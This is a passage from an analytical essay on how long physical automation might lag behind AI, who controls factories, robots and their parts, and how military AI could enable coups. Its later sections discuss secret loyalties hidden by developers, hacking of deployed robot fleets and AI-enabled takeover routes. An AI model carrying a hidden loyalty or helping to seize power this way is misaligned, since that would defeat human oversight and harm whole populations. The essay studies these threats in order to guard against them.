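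The humanoid shipment counts leave out other machines, which often do repetitive assembly and material handling better, according to the Stanford review. Conventional machines are cheaper and proven, but people still program them, clear their jams and repair them. A factory without people would need something flexible enough to do that work, and humanoids are the best-known candidates.

### Tesla's 20,000 robots a week

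In October 2026, TechRadar reported in the headline of *Unitree says its 'self-evolving robots' are the next big leap for humanoids* that Optimus production "ramps up to hit 20,000 robots a week". At that rate, Tesla would need two weeks to build as many humanoids as the whole world shipped in the first three quarters of 2026. But according to other reports from the same week, the Optimus production line had barely started.

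Tesla has installed most of a production line in Fremont, California, designed to make a million robots a year, or about 20,000 a week. Musk said reaching that rate would take at least a year, and possibly longer, because parts of the design are still changing. Tesla's quarterly report described an "early ramp" and gave no figure for current output, orders or sales, according to *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026).

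Later statements gave the same schedule. CFi.CN's *特斯拉Optimus量产提速 人形机器人进入0-1兑现期* (2026) reports that Tesla told shareholders it was aiming for volume production in the fourth quarter of 2027, and EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026) gives the same date. Deliveries to other companies should begin around the end of 2027, first for industrial jobs that are dangerous, repetitive or run around the clock.

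Even that date depends on the supply of about 10,000 parts, since a shortage of any one can delay the whole robot. The hands are the hardest to build because their fingers have to be soft enough to hold delicate things yet survive constant wear, and they can't heal as skin does. The custom gears also have reliability problems.

Interact Analysis expects a little over 700,000 humanoid robots to ship worldwide for real-world work in 2035, and doesn't expect them to take off commercially until after 2032. Tesla's line alone would produce more than that in a year if it reached full capacity. Either Tesla will take much longer than planned, the forecast is far too low, or many of the robots won't be used for useful work.

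### Waymo and permission to operate

Robots that work well and exist in large numbers may still have to wait for permission. The clearest case is Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. Google began the project in 2009, and in 2020 Waymo began offering the public rides without safety drivers. Fortune reported that by November 2026 Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, Waymo found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

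Despite that record, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways on November 11, 2026, after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or crashes, but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its cars kept running on city streets. Carscoops reported that by the end of the month Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one for a fault it could not yet fix.

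Regulators evidently judge robots by their oddest failures as well as their average safety. This makes sense because cars with the same software may share the same flaw, which can turn up in every city on the same day, while a bad human driver is a problem on only one road. Humanoids are at an earlier stage of the same process. Wang lists the lack of safety standards as a major barrier to using them around people, and expects most near-term deployments to be semi-autonomous, with human operators or fixed rules for some tasks.

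These barriers slow companies more than states. A government can exempt its own factories and bases from the rules, and no member of the public is at risk in a closed site. Armies already accept drones that would never pass a civilian safety test. But a ruler who waives the rules still bears the risk that the robots will fail. If every robot guard runs the same software, one unexpected situation could disable them all at once, so a cautious ruler would keep human guards for some time after the robots seemed ready.

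### Binder's case for a short lag

The best argument against a long lag comes from Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Binder's claim is about what happens once AI can do all the cognitive work that people do at a competitive cost, and Binder says current systems aren't close to that. The weakness of humanoids in 2026 is therefore no objection in itself. The argument runs as follows:

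1. An AI that can do every remote job can operate a robot, because remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation already demand real-time control, spatial reasoning, physical prediction and continual learning.
2. Hardware is good enough. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have since built structures underwater and performed surgery by remote control.
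3. Simple hands will do. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, and engineers can redesign production so that tools attach directly to robot arms.
4. Robots are cheap. They use parts similar to a car's, and a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks.
5. Investors would therefore pour money into robots, and production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

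An AI that can do every remote job that doesn't involve robots might still be unable to control them well. Engineers can think for an hour and then redo a drawing, so an AI could match them by deliberating slowly and checking its work. It can't do that while a glass is slipping from a robot's grip, so real-time control may arrive later than good engineering. If "every remote job" includes steering a robot from a distance, an AI that can do every remote job can control robots almost by definition, but that level of AI is also harder to reach. An AI could automate AI research, and start an intelligence explosion, some years before it could do every remote job in this wider sense. The lag between software and robots would be short if measured from when AI can do all these jobs, but longer if measured from when it can automate AI research, which is where software-first accounts of power start.

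Binder can reply that an AI good enough to automate AI research would also be very good at robotics research. It could design better simulations, find ways to learn from video, or train a small, fast network to handle a robot's reflexes. This is plausible, particularly since robot models use so little of the available computing power. But researchers would still have to test their ideas on physical robots, and a test such as running a gear until it wears out could still take three months.

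Teleoperation is stronger evidence. It proves that existing hardware can do skilled work when something intelligent controls it, and most of today's robot failures would turn out very differently with an expert at the controls. But, as Binder acknowledges, companies mainly paid for teleoperation when nobody could be there in person, so it didn't have to be as fast or as cheap as ordinary labour. A better test would have skilled operators run robots in a normal factory job for several months. If the robots worked almost as fast as the staff, better AI could close nearly all of the gap. If they worked at a third of the speed and kept breaking down, even a perfect AI would need better machines.

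The prostheses show that people can do a surprising amount without sensitive fingers. But most wearers still have one natural hand, and they feel some of the force through the cable and harness. Tesla's engineers, who know what cameras and motors can do, still count the hand among their hardest hardware problems. Redesigning the workplace, as Binder suggests, would avoid much of this problem, but it would require new tools and factories, which take time to build.

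Durability matters even more to the fourth step. A robot that wore out after a month, which is the failure Tesla is trying to rule out, would replace at most $21,600 of labour, less than the $30,000 it cost. But a robot that lasted a year would be a bargain even if it worked at half a person's speed for half the day. So Binder is right that price won't hold robots back once they are reasonably durable. Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500.

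Binder's answer to incomplete automation holds for economic growth but not for power. If people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before the economy ran short of workers, but those workers could still strike.

Binder's own forecast has production lagging by a few years, which is enough to keep the premise plausible. That is a long time for someone trying to turn a lead in AI into lasting power. At the 25-fold research speed in the AI 2027 scenario, three years would yield 75 years' worth of ordinary AI research, and a government would have the same three years to use its police, courts and army against the developer. The lag is short only by the standards of economic history, or beside our uncertainty about when general AI will arrive, next to which Binder calls such delays a rounding error.

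### How long each lag might last

No one has measured these lags, so any range is a judgement. The ranges below count from the point where AI matches people at nearly all remote work. Large-scale production means making about 10 million general-purpose robots a year.

| Lag | Reasonable range | What it mostly depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | 0 to 5 years | Whether AI learns real-time control from simulation and video or needs huge fleets of robots; how long hands and gears last |
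| Production | 3 to 8 years | How early investors build factories; the scarcest parts; whether car makers convert their plants |
| Deployment in closed sites and armies | A few months to 2 years | How many accidents the owner will accept; fear of a fault shared by every machine |
| Deployment among the public | 3 to 10 years | Safety standards, liability and the reaction to unusual failures |

The low end for capability assumes that Binder's first three steps hold. The high end allows for several generations of hardware, each of which must run for months before engineers learn what breaks. Companies are already training robot models and collecting data, so progress before the starting point could shorten either estimate.

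The production range assumes that shipments grow from about 50,000 in 2026. If they keep tripling every year, they reach 10 million a year in 2031, and if they only double, they get there in 2034. A boom of the kind Binder expects could be faster, especially if factories like Tesla's are already built when the AI improves. If companies can't make robots profitable, the industry could be much smaller by then, so the range extends to eight years.

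Adding the longest ranges together would exaggerate the total, because companies will expand factories and apply for permits while the robots are still improving. It seems plausible that large-scale automated industry will arrive roughly three to twelve years after AI matches people at cognitive work. Timothy B. Lee's fifty-year median is for a harder target, AI that needs no people at all, even in mines, chip plants and repair crews.

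The total lag also depends on what the robots are for. Outproducing the world would take many millions of them, so the full production lag would apply. A plotter who wanted a few thousand robot guards for one capital city would face almost no production lag, since manufacturers already ship about 5,000 humanoids a month, but would still have to wait for robots that could do a guard's job.

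## Who controls factories, robots and their parts

During the robotics lag, anyone who wants robots or factories has to get them from the people who already have them. The third premise is that those people are mostly not AI developers, and that a leader in AI can't quickly buy or copy what they have. It is easy to check who owns the factories but harder to say who controls them, because a developer whose AI runs a plant could have a lot of power over it without owning any of its machines.

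### Five layers of control

Control over an automated plant has at least five layers, and a different party can hold each one:

- Ownership is the legal right to appoint the managers, keep the profits and sell the plant.
- Physical possession belongs to whoever can lock the gates, cut the power and walk up to the machines.
- Software control belongs to whoever can change or stop the instructions that the machines follow.
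- Supply is control over what the plant needs to keep going, such as spare parts, materials and software updates.
- State authority is a government's power to give orders to everyone else on this list, by law and, if that fails, by force.

In ordinary business, the owner has control. Staff obey the managers the owner appoints, and suppliers deliver what they promised, because everyone expects the courts to enforce contracts.

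In a dispute, the people on the site may stop taking the owner's orders. They then decide what the plant does, but how long they can keep it running depends on their supplies.

In an emergency such as a war, a government can override ownership almost at once by sending police or soldiers to the site. But soldiers can't supply the passwords or spare parts the machines need. In 2022 Russian troops took nearly $5 million of farm machinery from a dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. They hauled some of it as far as Chechnya before learning that it had been locked remotely. The machines still had some value as scrap and spares, but nobody could drive them.

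### The fight over Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch-based chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, has had a dispute of this kind. It makes simple, cheap chips that cars need in large numbers. Its wafers, the silicon discs that hold the unfinished chips, came from Hamburg and Manchester. About 70% of its shipments then went through a packaging and testing plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

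On September 30, 2025, the Dutch minister of economic affairs invoked an emergency supply law against Nexperia. The Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) cites serious governance shortcomings and says that regular production could continue. A week later an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive and took control of Wingtech's votes, and China blocked exports from the Chinese plants, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia CEO suspended after Dutch intervention, China exports blocked* (2025). In November 2025, the minister suspended the order after China had acted to allow chip exports again, but the court's measures stayed in force. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) calls China's action a constructive step.

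Wingtech still owned the shares, but in practice it lost control of the European plants and kept the Chinese ones, where local managers continued to obey it. The Dutch side stopped sending wafers to China and could no longer use the Dongguan plant, so each half lacked what the other made. Global Times' *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, reports that Wingtech lost 406 million yuan in the first half of 2026, after a profit of 474 million a year earlier, and that the company blamed the missing wafers.

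Since then, both halves of Nexperia have been learning to operate without each other. The Chinese side began looking for other wafers in late 2025 and reached early production with Chinese manufacturers in July and August 2026. It had earlier said it had enough wafers for all of 2026, according to Techzine's *Nexperia live blog*, but in September its head still described the Dongguan plant as recovering. The Dutch side is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines.

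The Dutch courts have had much less effect in China. In November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia or face fines of up to €300 million in total, and Wingtech replied that the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). By then, a court in Dongguan had frozen 2.14 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets.

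In the Nexperia dispute, physical control of the plants mattered more than legal ownership, and each side controlled the plants in its own country. Each side also needed supplies from the other, which gave both of them leverage for about a year. Although that is short for an industrial dispute, it would be a long time during an intelligence explosion. Nexperia's chips are also among the easier ones to replace, so leverage over other chips could last longer.

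### An American AI in a German factory

The Nexperia dispute involved four of the layers but not software. For an example that includes software, suppose German shareholders own a German factory that builds 1,000 robots a month, and an American developer's AI runs it from a data centre in the United States. The AI plans production, steers the machines and finds faults.

If the developer withdraws the model, the damage depends on whether staff can still run the plant and on how soon the owner can install another model. Say the staff could make 400 robots a month without any AI, and the plant could make 900 with a rival's model:

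| Can staff run the plant without AI? | Months needed to switch models | Robots made in the first year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 1 | 10,300 |
| No | 1 | 9,900 |
| Yes | 6 | 7,800 |
| No | 6 | 5,400 |

With the original model it would have made 12,000. In this example, switching quickly protects the owner more than keeping experienced staff does. But if there is no rival model to switch to, the plant makes nothing without those staff. This is a problem for the gate claim, because the closer a factory comes to running without people, the more its owner depends on whoever supplies the AI.

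The developer would suffer too, because it would lose the factory's fees and every other customer would start looking for a second supplier. The owner also has to worry about the US government. The export controls of June 2026 could have stopped any factory abroad that ran on either of the two Anthropic models, even though neither company wanted that.

Suppose Germany seizes the plant, perhaps to keep the robots out of the developer's hands. It did something similar in September 2022, when it put the German subsidiaries of the Russian oil company Rosneft under state trusteeship. This gave it control of a big refinery at Schwedt that ran on Russian crude. The refinery kept working, but at well below capacity for months after Germany stopped taking Russian pipeline oil.

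At the robot factory, police could secure the buildings, the machines and the finished robots within a day. Germany could also order local staff to keep working, but it could not order engineers in California to keep the model running. If the factory had a copy of the model on its own servers, Germany might be able to keep using that version without updates, provided its experts could get past any encryption. Without a copy, the plant would be in the same position as if the model had been withdrawn.

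Germany would be much better at stopping the developer from getting robots than at making robots itself. That may be enough to support the gate claim. A developer that needs robots for lasting dominance needs the whole arrangement to work, so a state can stop it by breaking one part. The developer can also break the arrangement, but it would not get any robots by doing so.

A rival model that is nearly as good changes the bargaining more than either threat. Suppose the factory earns €100 million a year before AI fees with the developer's model, €90 million with a rival's and €30 million with neither. Without a rival, the developer can charge up to €70 million a year before the owner would do better using no AI. If a rival charges €5 million, the owner could keep €85 million by switching, so the developer can charge at most €15 million plus the cost of switching.

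The developer's leverage over the factory therefore depends on its lead over other developers. In software-first accounts, that lead grows enormously, which would restore the developer's bargaining power if the extra intelligence kept raising the factory's output. But it may not, because once several models are good enough to run the plant, a much smarter one might make only a few more robots from the same machines and steel.

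A worse possibility for Germany is that the developer withdraws nothing and instead gives the AI a hidden loyalty, lets it run the factory well for years and has it install the same loyalty in every robot the factory ships. Control of the software would then become physical possession wherever the robots were working. The owner could guard against this by testing the model, keeping the plant's network off the internet and using different suppliers' software in the robots. But nobody has a reliable way to find a loyalty that a capable developer has hidden well, so this seems more worrying than an open withdrawal.

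### Where the robots are

Most of the world's new industrial robots go to China. Factories installed 603,000 in 2025, up 11% on the year before, as Popa (2026), in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*, reports. The national figures come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026):

| Country | Industrial robots installed in 2025 | Share of the world total |
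| --- | --- | --- |
| China | 354,000 | 59% |
| United States | 38,500 | 6% |
| Japan | 36,200 | 6% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | 5% |
| Germany | just under 25,000 | 4% |
| India | 10,500 | 2% |
| All others | about 109,000 | 18% |

China produces roughly 30% of the world's manufactured goods by value, and its share of new robots is about twice that. Its share of robots already in use is smaller than its share of new ones. At the end of 2024, China had around 2 million robots in use, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026), or a little over 40% of the world total. Japan had 450,500, according to The Robot Report. The world total was 5 million at the end of 2025.

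These positions would take years to change. The IFR expects the Chinese market to grow by 5% to 10% a year until 2029. At that rate, American installations would have to double every year to overtake China's by 2029.

Foreign brands sold about 159,000 of the robots that China installed in 2025, or 45%, and their sales grew faster than those of Chinese brands. So many Chinese factories own their robots but get spare parts and updates from Japanese or European firms. A foreign supplier can also have a Chinese owner. The Wire China notes that KUKA, one of Germany's best-known robot makers, has belonged to the Chinese company Midea since 2016.

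Humanoid production is far more concentrated. Chinese manufacturers account for about 97% of global shipments, according to a report covered in *China now builds almost every humanoid robot shipped worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026). Morgan Stanley's earlier estimate for 2025 was about 90%. The American makers Figure, Tesla and Agility shipped a few hundred each that year, while China's AgiBot shipped about 5,100. Since most humanoids don't yet do useful work, the 97% share is better evidence of who could build millions of them than of who has a robot workforce today.

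The United States is weak in both kinds of robot. It has no major company that mass-produces industrial robots, and it gets most of their motors, gears and sensors from abroad, according to *Why The United States Needs Robots to Rebuild*, an article from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The best evidence for the third premise is that most of the leading AI developers are in the United States, while most of the robots are in China, whose government regards the United States as its main rival.

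### Parts that can stop a robot factory

A factory can't finish a robot if one part is missing, however cheap that part is. Controlling a single component can therefore matter more than its price suggests, and several countries control such a component.

Japan leads in making precision reducers, compact sets of gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Two Japanese companies, Harmonic Drive and Nabtesco, make about 70% of them, according to IndustryWeek's *The Robotics Supply Chain Already Has Winners and Losers*. Its author, an investor in robotics, argues that money alone isn't enough to enter this business, because it requires decades of experience with metals and precise machining.

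Reducers and motors form the actuators that move a robot. IndustryWeek puts actuators and gearboxes at 35% to 40% of a robot's cost, and the computer that controls it at 10% to 15%. China still depends on Japanese and German firms for high-end reducers, servo motors (motors that hold an exact position) and ball screws (which turn rotation into straight-line movement).

China is catching up, though it is hard to tell how fast. Stanciuc reports that more than half of the hundred key suppliers of parts such as reducers, servo motors and 3D sensors are Chinese, and CSIS cites an estimate that Chinese firms control over 60% of the supply chain for humanoid components. Both figures could be consistent with Japan's 70%, because the supplier count includes many firms that make cheaper parts, and a humanoid that greets shoppers can use lower-quality gears than a welding arm can.

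China's advantage is in magnets. Strong electric motors use rare-earth magnets, and China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Since April 2025, Chinese exporters have needed a separate licence for each sale of seven of these elements, including dysprosium and terbium, which keep magnets strong when a motor gets hot. That month, Musk told investors that the licences had affected work on Optimus, and that China wanted an assurance that the magnets wouldn't go into weapons.

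In October 2025, China announced much wider controls that covered even foreign products containing Chinese rare earths. It suspended them after a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. On November 9, 2026, it extended the suspension only until January 10, 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April licences still apply.

The suspended controls also cover some battery materials and technology. Robots that walk or drive need batteries, and one Chinese company, CATL, has more than a third of the world's battery market.

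The American advantage is in chips. IndustryWeek describes Nvidia's Jetson and Thor computers as the leading platform for robots that learn, largely because engineers already write their software for Nvidia's system. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, although it has changed the rules several times. Nexperia's troubles show that a shortage of basic chips can also stop production.

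No country controls everything a robot needs, as The Wire China concludes. China comes closest, and a cut-off would probably hurt it less than any other country. But a state that uses a chokepoint gives its customers a reason to find another supplier, as both halves of Nexperia did. Export controls are most useful to a government that needs to delay a rival for a year or two.

### Buying a way in

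The obvious objection to the third premise is that AI developers can easily afford to buy robot makers. In October 2025 SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, agreed to pay about $5.4 billion for the robotics business of ABB, a Swiss company and one of the world's biggest makers of industrial robots. That is about 0.5% of Anthropic's trillion-dollar valuation. A leading developer could buy several such companies with a small fraction of its own stock.

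An AI developer with a trillion dollars to spend could not buy industry as a whole. The buildings and equipment of American businesses are worth well over $20 trillion, so the money would buy less than 5% of them, and that total excludes Chinese industry. A developer's other assets are its models, its staff and its computing power, much of which it rents, while a car maker has plants, trained workers and contracts with thousands of suppliers. A large state can tax all of these companies, and the US government collects about $5 trillion a year.

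But a developer might need only one complete supply chain, from magnets and gears to finished robots, and enough plants to start expanding it, rather than 5% of everything. The third premise is much less secure against this narrower plan. The chain would still cross several borders, and each government along it could refuse to approve a sale. Midea needed about seven months to complete its purchase of KUKA, and Germany tightened its rules on foreign takeovers the following year. Governments would be more reluctant to approve a sale if they knew the buyer wanted a robot army.

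A developer could get robots more quickly by lending its AI to a manufacturer in return for them than by building its own factories, and this would cost little. But the manufacturer could end the partnership. Figure, the American humanoid maker, began working with OpenAI in early 2024 and left a year later to use its own models. A developer with a much larger lead would be harder to leave, because the manufacturer would have no comparable model to switch to.

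If a developer licensed one model to thousands of factories, it would have software control over more of the world's industry than it could afford to buy. Most owners would still have the support of their staff and governments, at least at first. Licensing looks more dangerous than buying factories because nobody would have an obvious moment to object, and each owner would have a good commercial reason to join.

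The usual objection to all three plans is that physical capital is too large and too dispersed, and takes too long to build. Build time doesn't apply to purchases, since the factories already exist. The better objection is that a purchase gives the developer only ownership, which didn't keep Wingtech in control once a government intervened. To keep its factories through a serious conflict, the developer would need good relations with the state where they are, or enough force to hold them.

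A superintelligent AI could shorten some of these delays. It might work out the metallurgy that Nabtesco's engineers learned over decades, or design a robot that uses ordinary steel gears and weaker magnets. Someone would still have to build the machine tools and the plant. A developer might get past most of the obstacles if it had several years to buy, license and redesign without being noticed, but probably not if other people saw what it was doing after a few months.

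### Owners who already have both

Some companies that develop AI already own a large physical business, so they don't have to buy one. Amazon trains its own models and has more than a million robots in its warehouses. Alphabet has the Gemini models and Waymo's cars. Neither makes its own robots on the scale that the gate claim requires, and no one person at either company controls as many parts of the chain as Elon Musk does.

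Elon Musk runs two companies, Tesla and SpaceX, that together cover most of the chain from AI models to factories and robots. Tesla has car and battery factories and is preparing to mass-produce its humanoid robot, Optimus. SpaceX has rockets, satellites and, since it merged with Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, data centres and the Grok models. Tesla's cars already carry Grok.

Elon Musk has been unusually open about wanting control of Tesla's robots. In January 2024 he said he would be uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics without about 25% of the votes. In October 2025 he told investors he didn't want to build a "robot army" unless he had a strong influence over it, because shareholders might otherwise remove him. The next month shareholders approved a pay plan worth up to $1 trillion in shares if he meets its targets, including delivering a million robots.

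A merger of Tesla and SpaceX would have given Elon Musk much more control. *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders* (Dow, 2026) reports that the two boards formed special committees in October 2026 to explore a merger, and that it would have diluted every shareholder except Musk. According to *SpaceX-Tesla merger could provide 56% voting control for Elon Musk* (Mullick, 2026), he could have ended up with 56% of the votes in the combined company. With that majority, he could have outvoted all the other shareholders combined.

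On December 7, 2026, Tesla announced that its merger talks with SpaceX had ended because the companies couldn't agree on terms, including how much each was worth (CBS News' *Tesla and SpaceX end merger talks after failing to reach agreement* (2026)). Tesla's shares fell more than 9% before the market opened, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla, SpaceX call off merger talks after valuation deadlock* (2026). Even the person who runs both companies couldn't combine them at will, so other owners still matter in ordinary business. But the companies can still trade with each other without a merger, and Tesla can run its robots on SpaceX's models.

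Votes would protect Musk from shareholders but not from governments. Tesla's most productive car plant is in Shanghai, where the Chinese state could take it over in a day. Its plant near Berlin is like the German case, except that the American company also owns the building. Tesla's Optimus robots also need magnets that may require a Chinese export licence.

Tesla would still have power over its robots after selling them, because it would send their software updates. Customers would own and house the robots, but Tesla could change or stop a million of them in one night. Chinese makers will have the same power over their robots in other countries. Governments can ban such robots or cut them off from the network, as long as they act before they come to depend on the robots.

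A public quarrel in June 2025 showed how awkward the US government's dependence on SpaceX can be. President Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Elon Musk's companies, and Musk said SpaceX would start decommissioning Dragon, the only American spacecraft then regularly carrying astronauts to the space station. Musk retracted this within hours, and the government kept most of its SpaceX contracts because no other supplier was ready to take over.

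## Automated weapons and supply lines

An army can seize a robot factory from its owner, so the people who command armed force have the final say over the physical base. But they depend on soldiers, who can refuse orders. Premise four is that automated force would end this dependence and let a ruler hold a country against the wishes of nearly everyone in it.

### Why plotters need soldiers

A military coup succeeds when most of the army decides not to fight it. Davidson takes this account from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* in Filan's interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Few soldiers want to shoot people from their own army, so when someone announces a coup, they try to guess who will win and avoid being on the losing side. Before the coup, soldiers may defend a government they dislike because they expect everyone else to defend it.

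Plotters try to reverse that expectation. They capture a radio station and announce, without exaggerating too much, that senior generals support them. Or they call the top commanders to a meeting and declare that everyone in the room has agreed to the coup. If nobody objects, each commander leaves thinking the others support it. A tenth of an army can defeat the other nine-tenths this way, even if they would all have preferred the old government, because they never find out that they agree with one another.

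The same dependence on soldiers can make a coup fail. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the attempt collapsed within three days. Plotters can also lose power after a successful coup. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back, partly because its soldiers belonged to the same society as the people refusing to cooperate.

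Obedient robots would have stormed the parliament building. But Singh's account also suggests that a small robot force could be worse than a human one at starting a coup. When a human battalion turns on the government, other soldiers learn that people like them no longer support it, whereas a robot battalion shows only that someone has the control codes. Soldiers who would hesitate to fire on their comrades may also readily fire on machines. A plotter with only a few robots could easily lose to a hostile human army.

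This changes once the rest of the army is automated too. Davidson told Filan that a coup could succeed if 10% of an army's AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. So a seemingly sensible rule that military robots should stand by whenever they can't tell which orders are lawful would give a plotter the neutrality that earlier plotters had to bluff to get.

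### Which weapons replace the soldier

A person flies a remotely piloted drone the whole way and decides when to strike. A partly autonomous weapon does some of this itself, such as following a planned route or chasing a vehicle for the last few hundred metres after an operator has picked it out. A fully autonomous weapon finds, chooses and attacks its targets under general orders, without a person approving each strike.

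The number of people a commander needs falls steeply from one kind to the next. The ratios behind this table are invented, and the table leaves out everyone who repairs or supplies the machines:

| Kind of weapon | Assumed staffing | People needed to operate 1,000 at once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remotely piloted | A crew of three for each machine | 3,000 |
| Partly autonomous | One supervisor for 50 machines | 20 |
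| Fully autonomous | One person who gives the orders | 1 |

Remote piloting protects soldiers but does little to reduce a ruler's dependence on them. Each pilot can refuse to fire, and often sees the target more closely than a gunner would. The weapon also needs a radio or satellite link, and its operator can also refuse. In 2022, Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, near Crimea for a naval drone attack.

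The danger that the premise describes probably begins before weapons become fully autonomous. Only full autonomy removes the need for human cooperation in the fighting itself, but a ruler who needs just 20 supervisors can choose each of them personally, pay them well and keep their families close. Dictators have found it easier to assemble a small loyal guard than a loyal army. However, a single supervisor who changed sides would take 50 machines with them.

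Machines make a ruler independent of people only if they are both autonomous and obedient to that ruler. An autonomous robot that reliably refused illegal orders would restrain a ruler much as a conscientious soldier does, and perhaps better, since it has no family that anyone could threaten.

### Four routes to a coup with military AI

Forethought's paper on AI-enabled coups describes four ways in which someone could get control of such machines:

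| Route | What the plotter does | Must the military automate first? | Whom it favours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flawed command structure | Gives illegal orders to machines that put one person's commands first | Yes | Heads of state and senior officers |
| Secret loyalties | Calls on a loyalty that developers hid in the machines | Yes | Leaders of the top AI project |
| Compromise of deployed systems | Hacks the machines, then disables some and uses others | Yes | Anyone with sole access to the best hacking AI |
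| Rapid secret build-up | Builds a private force before others can react | No | AI executives with their own industry; leaders who can misuse military procurement |

The flawed command structure seems the most likely of these, because a head of state can ask for it openly. Davidson told Filan that it might be completely legal under current US law to program robot soldiers to follow the president's instructions. Forethought imagines a system trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear guidance on which comes first. Human operators of today's military AI are left to judge what is legal. To do better, an army would have to accept robots that sometimes refuse an order even when a general insists it is lawful, which generals would understandably resist.

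Secret loyalties in AI systems favour developers instead. Testing a weapon thoroughly before buying it may be too late, because the AI systems that designed it may already have been disloyal. Forethought recommends that armies build their AI systems with several independent suppliers. That would limit how many machines any one developer could control, but it would help much less if the other suppliers' machines did not intervene against the disloyal ones.

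Hacking could defeat even a well-designed chain of command. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a president who can't get his way with the legislature hacks his own country's military robots, disables some of them and uses the rest to impose martial law. Breaking into so many systems at once could be possible because a rushed military might build most of its machines with the same software, so a few flaws could expose nearly all of them.

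A secret build-up is the only route that works against an army of people, and it is the hardest for the plotter to carry out. Anyone raising a private army today needs many people and a lot of time, so others notice. In Forethought's example, a company automates its own workforce and builds a huge base of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company, the chief executive has the robots make an army of tiny drones. The company could hide the drones but would struggle to hide the factories, and a government that saw them being built would have time to act. This route is mostly unavailable during the robotics lag, because nobody has factories that can build an army without workers.

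All four routes need physical automation, which supports the gate claim. In three of them, though, the state buys the robots and the plotter doesn't have to own any. The plotter needs only the rank to command them, a hidden loyalty built into them, or a way to hack them. So a government's advantage over a developer could last only until its army buys the developer's products. An army that automated late out of caution would be safe from these three routes for longer, but it might fear losing a war to a less cautious one.

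### A few battalions, or 160 million guards

Forethought also argues that a coup could become possible before a military is fully automated, since some past coups needed only a few battalions. A battalion usually has 500 to 1,000 soldiers, so three might total 2,000.

Holding down a population that resists takes far more troops or robots than a coup. The US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual gives a common minimum of 20 troops or police for every 1,000 residents. At that ratio, a country of 50 million people would need 1 million, and a world of 8 billion would need 160 million, or 80,000 times as many as the coup. If factories made 10 million suitable robots a year, building the larger force would take 16 years. Many places wouldn't resist, and better surveillance and armed drones might cut the number needed by nine-tenths, but the force would still have to be vastly larger than the one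 used in the coup.

Seizing one government therefore takes far less automation than dominating the world, and it could happen much earlier in the robotics lag. But the figure of a few battalions understates the force needed in a stable democracy, where the rest of the army would be much less likely to stand aside. In Washington, 2,000 robots could seize a few buildings, but they would then face over a million active troops who had good reason to think their own side would win.

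### What Ukraine's drones replace

Ukraine is the best evidence of how far machines can replace soldiers when an army badly wants them to. In July 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that the country made 10 million drones a year and was aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). People had been sceptical when he first promised one million. At 10 million a year, or about 27,000 a day, Ukraine makes nearly as many drones in two days as the world's humanoid robot makers shipped in the first nine months of 2026.

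The production lag that holds back humanoids therefore hardly applies to simple flying weapons. Most of these drones are small and cheap, and many fly only once. The larger ones that can reach far into Russia are much rarer. Ukraine was making about 300 a day in August 2026 and planned to reach 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). At 300 a day, they are about 1% of all the drones Ukraine makes.

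Drones now carry out more than 95% of battlefield strikes, according to Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister who called for an "Army of Robots" (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Their share of losses may be lower, since several drones may hit one vehicle while a single artillery shell may wound several people. Ukraine's defence ministry counts 302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by drones between January and late October 2026, with the highest monthly total, almost 34,000, in March (Rushton, 2026, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*). ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) gives the same total, but ArmyInform is a Ukrainian military news agency, so this doesn't confirm the count independently, and Ukraine has an obvious reason to overstate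 Russian losses.

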